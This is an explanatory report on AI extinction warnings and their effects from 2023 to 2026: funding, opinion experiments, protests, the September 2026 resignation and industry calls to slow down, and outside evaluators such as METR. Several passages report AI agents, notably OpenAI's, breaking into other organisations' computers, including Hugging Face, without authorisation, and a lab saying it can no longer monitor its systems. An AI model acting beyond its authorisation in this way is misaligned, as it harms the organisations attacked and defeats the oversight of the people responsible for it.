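Companies moved faster. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a $10 million safety fund, and in December OpenAI announced another $10 million in grants. Both may have been responses to that year's warnings or to politicians' discussions of regulation. The large increase in funding came later. Longview directed less than $30 million in 2024, more than $60 million in 2025 and about $177 million in the first half of 2026.

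Unprompted awareness among Americans also rose between 2024 and 2026, but it is unlikely to have caused the growth in funding. Dustin Moskovitz, Cari Tuna and Tallinn had been paying for this research for years before ChatGPT. They and donors like them could now give more. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. Progress in AI both made such shares valuable and gave the public more reason to worry.

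Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that if grants for AI safety research increasingly come from AI fortunes, independent scrutiny of the companies will depend on their share prices. A crash would then cut the budgets of the people checking the models, even if the models were no less dangerous. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Berger's foundation.

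Funding can also come before public attention. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave $4 million in general support to the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement at the end of May. The grant helped fund the organisation, but it does not show that Open Philanthropy paid for the statement itself.

### Money promised since September 2026

The pledges made after the September warnings are far larger than any before them, but almost none of the money is yet committed to safety research. In October, amid growing debate over how to distribute wealth from AI, Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund holding 5% of its shares (Reuters, *Factbox-Anthropic's public benefit fund and how it compares*, 2026). Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, valued the fund at about $74 billion at the share price on 23 November. Employees had pledged shares worth around $23 billion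 at a slightly higher price, and the company's matching gifts would add roughly $53 billion. Anthropic's seven founders also say they will give away 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price.

Excluding the founders' share, this came to about $144 billion on that day. If one per cent of it reached AI safety research, that would be $1.4 billion, not far below what all the funders in the bulletin expected to give in 2026.

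Some of the promised money has no payment deadline, and some may never be paid. Anthropic has set no timetable for its fund. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Anthropic describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its filing for the share sale. Donors can also leave gifts in charitable accounts that have no deadline for paying them out.

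The pledged money is also not reserved for AI safety. Anthropic's existing commitments include $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs and $50 million for charities around San Francisco, the first of which included a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme. Pollard found that groups that give cash to poor households or study the welfare of wild animals are preparing for donations from the company's staff. Some of those staff will surely give to safety research, but they have many other causes to choose from.

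September's warnings are a poor explanation for most of these gifts. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, recalled in April 2025 that when he and Dario Amodei were doctoral students, they had discussed which charities do the most good. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company's matching gifts were also large enough to appear as a cost in figures it showed possible investors before the share sale. The sale explains the timing of the announcements better, because it turned private holdings into something people could plan to give away. The sale raised $81.3 billion for the company, about 45 times the safety funders' expected total for the year.

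In October the chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million over five years to British researchers for AI safety work. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) notes that this is computing capacity rather than grants. It could still matter a great deal to a university group that has ideas for experiments on large models but no way to run them. The pledge also brings more work to cloud companies, which are among Nvidia's customers.

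One smaller commitment that autumn was aimed at public attention. In October, Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement had committed $10 million to journalism about AI. If Americans become more aware of the risk after reading that coverage, the funding will have preceded the increase in awareness.

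## Experiments and campaigns: what warnings of extinction do to opinion and action

Donors who fund journalism about AI and scientists who sign letters about extinction expect warnings to change minds. Critics fear that the warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, but three experiments with 10,800 people found little sign that they make people worry less about those harms. Still, warnings of extinction seem poor at getting people to act. In an October 2025 survey of Americans, extinction came last of six themes when people chose the most compelling messages about AI. In February 2026, about 300 people joined a London march that its organisers called the largest protest about AI so far.

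### The distraction argument, premise by premise

The distraction argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People, newspapers and governments can attend to only so much at once.
2. Talk of extinction takes up attention that would otherwise go to harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fraud and job losses.
3. Problems that lose attention later lose money, staff and legislation.
4. Talk of extinction therefore leaves the victims of present harms worse off.

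Few people dispute that attention is limited, and Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* applied this point in 2023 to institutions as well as individuals. It is less clear where attention to extinction comes from. It might displace attention to football or the war in Iran, or it might make people curious about AI's other dangers. It is also uncertain whether attention leads to resources, since in the policy histories that Good Authority described, major laws were no more likely on the issues the public ranked first than on other issues.

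*Nature* took up the argument in an editorial in June 2023, weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction. An extract in AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* gives two reasons for objecting to talk of extinction. First, the image of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race to build it, which brings investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. Second, such talk lets a narrow group of executives and engineers dominate the debate. Neither reason depends on attention being limited. The editorial concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a statement that *Big bang, low bar* quotes in order to dispute.

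Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in Scientific American that research from AI companies misdirects regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quotes Dylan Baker, an engineer at a research institute that studies AI's present harms, who called the warnings "self-serving hype". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, but it would not rule out a catastrophe. Bender repeated her argument in May 2026, telling the BBC that companies were saying "look over here" while they damaged the environment and exploited workers (Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026)).

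New warnings, beginning with an Anthropic researcher's resignation in September 2026, revived the dispute. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious because company heads spoke of extinction just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, complained that the coverage omitted the words "fascism", "corruption" and "deregulation". Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) pointed to the use of unready systems in war and health care. Futrelle (2026), also writing from the left, disagreed in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, treating fear as a reason to regulate aggressively.

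Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that the researchers who warned of extinction were sincere, but agrees with Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert, that such claims can serve as a smokescreen whether or not anyone intends it. Ball also objects to how coverage assigns blame. Reporters described the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face as having "gone rogue". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, replied that OpenAI's engineers had turned off safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Such coverage could mislead people about who made a company's mistakes, even if it drew more attention to them.

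Philosophers have also examined the argument. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct it as the claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. They find little evidence for any of these four effects. For example, the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and oil and tobacco executives dominated policy debates by playing down danger. They concede that some trade-offs are real, since cleaning biased material out of training data helps with present harms but may do nothing about a system that escapes control. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so critics may want a second opinion on how fairly the evidence was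 weighed.

### What five headlines did to people's worries

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested whether the argument holds for ordinary readers. They ran three experiments on Prolific, the survey website that the Existential Risk Observatory also uses. Each experiment had different participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

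The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

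Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they ran many tests.

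| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
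| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of existential danger by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Ratings of immediate harm mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. Only one result looks like distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this result, and its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. The simple average of the two experiments is a fall of about 0.15 points, so if extinction headlines do distract people in this way, the effect is slight.

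In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is strange if they took the existential outcomes literally, since everyone dying is worse than losing a job. Some may have given high impact ratings to anything that sounded serious.

The study's title is stronger than its data justify, and parts of the text are equally strong. At the end of their results, Hoes and Gilardi more cautiously report no "consistent evidence" of distraction, and in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Five headlines are also much less exposure than weeks of front-page coverage. And people using a rating scale can rate extinction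 as more worrying without rating deepfakes as less so, while an editor with limited front-page space or a senator with limited time has to choose between them.

### Money and lawmakers' time

Hoes and Gilardi therefore tested the public's concern but not the effect on institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating their result as evidence against distraction in individuals but the effect on agendas, funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

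Swoboda and colleagues' discussion of resources relies largely on a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and describes himself as closer to the people who worry about existential risk. Grunewald looked for signs that groups working on present harms had suffered after that spring's warnings, and found that their funding had grown. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. The Ford Foundation's annual support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Baker worked, rose from about $330,000 to $550,000. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, although they set no timetable.

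Grunewald also compared web searches from January 2022 onwards, adjusting for general interest in AI. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a typical swing), searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. Most other topics showed no clear change. The method is valid only if nothing else affected several of these searches at once, which is unlikely. Grunewald considered the result weak.

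The evidence on how officials spend their time is mixed. At Bletchley, three of the four round tables on risk concerned subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. British officials said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with those issues. Biden's executive order also dealt with present harms such as bias and fraud. Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes the same season he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk.

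None of this evidence shows what would have happened without the warnings. ChatGPT made every question about AI more prominent, so groups working on bias might have gained even more money and attention if nobody had mentioned extinction. Funders also take months to decide on grants, so an analysis from 2023 could detect only the quickest effects.

The policy reversal of 2025 offers another test. If concern about extinction had been crowding out present harms, those harms should have regained attention when the American and British governments stopped talking about AI safety. Instead, work on bias at the British institute lost the most. A government that dislikes regulating AI will probably neglect both subjects, and one that wants to regulate may take up both, so attention to them can rise and fall together even if they compete for officials' time.

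Grunewald thought the disagreement was really about how large the risks are. People who regard extinction by AI as a fantasy will think any money spent on preventing it is wasted, even if none of it came from work on bias. But someone who puts the chance at 10% might accept some loss of attention to present harms, and would think it reckless not to.

### Which messages move people to act

Campaigners can't tell from people's concern alone what will get them to write to a legislator. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and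 least compelling.

In this method, called maximum difference scaling, even someone who would give every message eight out of ten on an ordinary scale has to reject one in each question. Each participant answered 15 questions with four messages each, so they saw each message about three times on average, which was enough to rank all 18.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, while people more often rejected those about inequality and mental health. Existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six themes. Messages about children varied least in appeal, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording.

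Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a rapid takeover by self-improving AI feels unreal to them. They also engage more readily with dangers they can connect to their own lives. The survey did not test these explanations against one another, but it casts some doubt on the first, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death and did better than messages about extinction. Familiarity may explain the difference. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, moved viewers because many of them remembered the Second World War and all of them had heard of Hiroshima.

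The ranking is only relative, so the top message might persuade half the country or almost nobody. Each theme's score also averages only three messages. One unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled the mental-health theme's average below neutral. Different wording might also have raised the score for existential risk, though probably not above the score for jobs.

Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, which people often do badly. In focus groups for the same project, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the danger as political. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain. A theme can therefore score highest in the survey without leading many people to write to Congress.

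The researchers all have a professional interest in showing that the choice of message matters. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk, and their co-authors come from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They aim to create "policy demand" for limits on AI. But they also take extinction seriously and would presumably have been pleased to find that people respond to warnings about it.

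They recommend mobilising people over jobs and children so that governments come under pressure to control AI in general. This could reverse the distraction argument, with concern about nearer harms drawing attention away from existential risk. Parents who campaign about chatbots may win a law on chatbots and then stop campaigning, even if the law does nothing about systems that could escape human control.

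### An audience at Harvard

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the opposite approach and states its thesis about superintelligence in its title. Soares summarised the case in a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

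*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the event's audience. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed matching anonymous surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this was a move of only one step, because people chose from seven broad ranges. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

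People who knew least about the subject changed most:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row represents two people, and the table omits one participant who had heard nothing about the arguments before. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so an hour of discussion may have affected how much people thought they had known beforehand.

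The audience also rated its agreement with the 2023 statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93% before the event to 96% afterwards. In a national poll in July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

These comparisons show how unusual the audience was. People who spend an evening at a talk with that title are likely to be worried already, or at least willing to be persuaded. Because the audience selected itself, the results can't be used to estimate what the public, or even people at Harvard, think, or to assume that the same talk would change the minds of people who would never have attended. Half of those present did not complete both surveys, and anyone who left early in irritation would be missing from the results.

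The study also lacked a control group. Something about the evening very probably changed people's answers, since little else happened to them in that hour. But the survey can't distinguish the effect of the arguments from the effect of sitting among worried people, or of wanting to please a speaker who was also running the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure and note that anonymity reduces it. A better design would give a randomly chosen half of the volunteers a talk by a sceptic instead, and survey both halves again a month later. Without such a follow-up, nobody knows whether the six-point change lasted.

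The Harvard result, the message tests and Hoes and Gilardi's findings are compatible because they concern different outcomes. The headlines affected concern, the talk affected beliefs about probability, and the forced choice came closest to measuring priority. People who choose to hear the argument at length can come to think extinction more probable, but might still pick a message about their children when asked what would make them write to Congress. A theme can also lose a forced choice without making anyone less worried about the theme that wins.

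### Signatures and marches

On 22 October 2025, two days after the message survey began, the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. This is a much stronger demand than the institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, among the first supporters. The statement soon had more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

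The statement's own page lists 71,390 signatures in an undated count, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Another list on the Future of Life Institute's website appears to give 134,015, perhaps because it is more recent. Polls suggest that far more people are concerned. In September 2026, 37% of Americans polled by Public First said the risk to humanity was significant or almost certain, which would be nearly 100 million adults. Even if all 134,015 signatories were American, they would equal about one in 700 of those adults.

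Signing takes little effort and does not prove a fear of extinction, since the statement's introduction also mentions economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and national security. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* campaign, from autumn 2026, covers even more concerns. Led by online video makers who claim a combined 300 million-plus subscribers, it asks people to support a global slowdown through international agreements. Its page says that AI "could also be the last" thing to happen to humanity, then moves quickly to scams, deepfakes, children and copied artists. This resembles the approach the message tests supported, though the Center for AI Safety, which is to deliver the signatures to lawmakers, is best known for its statement on extinction.

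Marching takes more effort than signing. On 28 February 2026 more than 300 people walked from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta, according to PauseAI (2026), a campaign group that helped organise the march. They wanted the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause. *One year of PauseAI UK* puts the number at around 300 and calls the march a success in coalition building, because another organiser, Pull the Plug, focuses on existing harms. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk and other speakers about other effects of AI. Some of the marchers may not have feared extinction, but the march and its press coverage were shared by two causes that supposedly compete for attention.

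Protests grew during the year, but unevenly:

| Date in 2026 | Place | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | About 300 |
| 17 September | San Francisco | About two dozen |
| 21 November | PauseAI rally | About 1,000 |
| 5 December | London | Hundreds |

The San Francisco protest took place while warnings of extinction were on front pages around the world. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reports that it began on a Thursday morning outside a software conference. That probably did not help turnout. On the same day, International Business Times UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported a protest outside Downing Street. The figures for November and December come from Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. The December march also opposed the spread of data centres, and one of its organisers was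 an environmental movement with experience of organising large protests.

American organisers also sought a broad coalition. They called a national walkout for 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) describes that day's rally outside OpenAI's headquarters. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* quotes an AI researcher's warning that AI could kill everyone, but the partners it lists include a nurses' union, the Women's March and groups that campaign on climate and water. A large turnout for such a coalition would be weak evidence of how many people feared extinction.

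A small turnout is also weak evidence about whether people sincerely believe the warnings. A nurse in Leeds might honestly believe there is a one-in-ten chance that AI will kill her family and still not join a march in London. The trip would cost her £60 and take up her only free Saturday, and one more person in a crowd of 300 would barely change the march's effect. If the march did succeed, her family would be just as safe whether or not she had gone. She may also doubt that company heads would do what protesters demand, or she may never have heard about the march. Whether people march depends on habits and organisation as well as on what they believe. Trippenbach and colleagues sorted the public into 20 groups and found that only five combined unusual concern about AI, or jobs exposed to it, with a readiness to take civic action.

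Her absence does show that the risk was not her priority that Saturday. Before suspecting her of insincerity, one would want to see her refuse something easy that could plausibly make a difference. Legislators face that choice more often than nurses do, because a legislator who calls extinction a real danger can be asked to vote for a modest testing requirement.

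## The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher little known outside AI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Four days later, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI said that AI development should slow down. By early December, Anthropic had let outside evaluators into its offices and OpenAI had signed agreements with four assessors, but a common limit on the pace of development was still a proposal.

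### From the Astra launch to Amodei's essay

*Ten days that changed the course of AI* (Bensinger and Seetharaman, 2026), a Reuters account, begins on 3 September, when OpenAI presented a new model called Astra. "Welcome to the AGI era," its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters. Moments earlier, the company had admitted that it was increasingly unable to control or even monitor its own systems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the more capable models become, the harder it is to understand exactly what they can do. OpenAI still released Astra immediately. In the preceding weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers without authorisation.

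Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, though not fake. He wrote that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop superintelligence, and he left the industry.

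The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and a 10% chance would be about 1% a year if the risk were constant. This was a personal estimate, and many researchers had given odds at least as high in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. But Hubinger added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

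On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was his alarm at the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Such a catastrophe would fall far short of extinction, but he expected the possible damage to keep growing if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

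Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic only to the first step. The second may break competition law, because competitors would be agreeing to slow down together, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wanted an American antitrust waiver.

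"Pacing" did not mean halting. Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026 he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Sam Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Isaac's *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Altman went further than the other two by promising that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he expected the shift towards safety to have downsides,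 but thought they were worth accepting to maintain confidence in American companies.

Coxon's resignation probably affected the timing of Amodei's essay more than its contents. Both of Amodei's reasons predated the resignation, as did his slogan, which came from the statement that 1,171 employees of AI companies had signed in July.

### Why this resignation spread

Other insiders had left with warnings before. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 was international news, but unlike Coxon, he was already one of the most famous scientists in the field. Jan Leike, who was more senior than Coxon, complained publicly when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 that safety had come second to products, but rival companies did not respond by calling for a slowdown.

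Hubinger's reply is part of the explanation. A company can usually portray a departing employee as disgruntled or mistaken, but Stanciuc points out that this is much harder when the person in charge of the work publicly agrees with the employee. Stanciuc also notes that the reply was neither leaked nor taken out of context. The reply gave journalists a figure as well, a 10% chance of extinction. Nine days later, *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) opened with that figure rather than the resignation.

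Serving staff had given such confirmation before, however. The July statement had far more signatures, including Pachocki's, but had no comparable effect. It made a technical request and did not mention extinction. "AI could kill all humans" needs no explanation, so the bluntness of Hubinger's reply may have mattered as much as his job.

The break-ins and the new model made the warning easier to believe. In 2023, people who warned about uncontrollable AI were describing systems that did not exist yet, but by September 2026 a reporter could describe agents that had already attacked a company. Joe Benton, another researcher who had recently left Anthropic, told Reuters that there was "no way to oversee them at the scale at which we're training them". OpenAI had said something similar about its own systems on 3 September. Neither that admission nor the earlier disclosures had started a wave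 of this size, so they probably made people more receptive to the warning, and the resignation gave them someone to listen to.

Bensinger and Seetharaman call Coxon's posts "unexpectedly viral". A post about AI can reach a huge audience on X without any resignation or break-in. According to *AI could kill all humans!* (Stewartson, 2026), an investor's February 2026 post, "Something Big Is Happening", got well over 100 million views. Yet the heads of rival companies did not jointly call for a slowdown until September. Virality can explain how ordinary people heard of Coxon, but the executives needed other reasons to respond. Amodei's essay then gave the newspapers a second, larger story.

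All this happened within ten days, so nobody can separate the causes cleanly. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above $1 trillion, which made almost anything their staff said about the business newsworthy.

### Hoax, panic or marketing

President Trump called the alarm a "hoax", wrote of "a sick conspiracy going on against AI and data centers", and said that any slowdown would only benefit China. He also blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. His point about China is a serious argument against slowing down alone, and Amodei shared enough of that concern to want other countries involved. But it is not evidence that the danger is imaginary, because a race can be dangerous even if a country would lose by leaving it. Chinese state media accused Amodei of using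 Cold War tactics to preserve an American monopoly.

In *The Birth of a Panic*, Thorne (2026) suspected an organised campaign, mainly because prominent media and legislators took up an unknown man's warning almost at once and activists seemed to have legislation ready. But viral posts also spread quickly when nobody organises them, and Kingdon's account of policy windows predicts that advocates will have proposals ready long before a crisis. To show that there was a campaign, Thorne would have needed messages, payments or plans from before 8 September.

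Critics on the left saw the warnings as marketing. Stewartson called them "psyops" by the chatbot industry. He traced them to 2022, when a Google engineer claimed that a chatbot was sentient and Google fired him. In Stewartson's view, OpenAI and Anthropic embraced the myth that Google had rejected. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball similarly regards extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed. Marketing better explains warnings from a chief executive with shares to sell than those from Coxon, who gave up his career in the industry.

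*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a stronger argument about commercial interest because it doesn't depend on anyone lying. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine and agrees that competition makes the risks worse. But Anthropic was winning the race at the time, had just had two profitable quarters, and was telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. A slowdown on terms the leading company proposes could protect its lead, so Karpf wanted someone else to set the pace.

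Bode's stronger objection was that neither Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for only four months, nor Hubinger had the experience or credentials to predict mass extinction. Knowing how to train a model does not qualify someone to forecast the fate of humanity, and Hubinger published no calculation behind his 10%. Bode also found no evidence that software was about to gain human-level awareness, but this does not address the warnings, since a system that pursues a badly specified goal could be dangerous without being aware of anything. He did accept that automated hacking had become frighteningly fast and that criminals could use AI agents to build weapons or attack power grids.

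Mueller, a political scientist, pointed instead to past predictions of catastrophe. After the First World War, a British prime minister predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. H. G. Wells announced the end of "everything we call life" after the Second World War, and in 1979 Hans Morgenthau, an eminent scholar of international relations, thought the world was heading for nuclear war. These false alarms are a good reason to distrust confident predictions, but they are weaker evidence against a 10% estimate, because a danger with a 10% chance of happening will fail to happen nine times out of ten. The record also could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would have survived to compile it.

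### What the companies changed

| Date in 2026 | Commitment | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Anthropic will embed outside evaluators | Begun, with six people from one organisation |
| 12 September | OpenAI will do the same | Agreements with four assessors, apparently with less access |
| 18 September | Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion each in evaluation | Planned over five years |
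| 29 September | Six companies promise internal controls and outside evaluation | Voluntary |
| 12 September onwards | Companies or governments will limit the rate of progress | Proposed |

Anthropic was the first to act. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announces that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received desks, equipment and the use of internal tools. METR had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports in the previous year, so the September pledge expanded an arrangement that predated the public's attention.

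METR's first results came out on 5 November and dealt with Amodei's first worry, AI that speeds up AI research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable worry for a company that wants to slow the race. But readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. Under the agreement, METR could at least say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether the findings depended on it.

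In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. However, they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that METR could not do the job. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a building that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought a financial auditor in that position would probably have to withdraw. METR is also small, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. The November publications partly answer the charge of dependence, because a captive evaluator is unlikely to have publicized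 the redactions. They do not answer the charge about authority, because METR could only publish, whereas the bank supervisors Amodei cited as a precedent have a government behind them.

The agreement with Accenture, a consulting firm, involves much more money. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way of paying for them.

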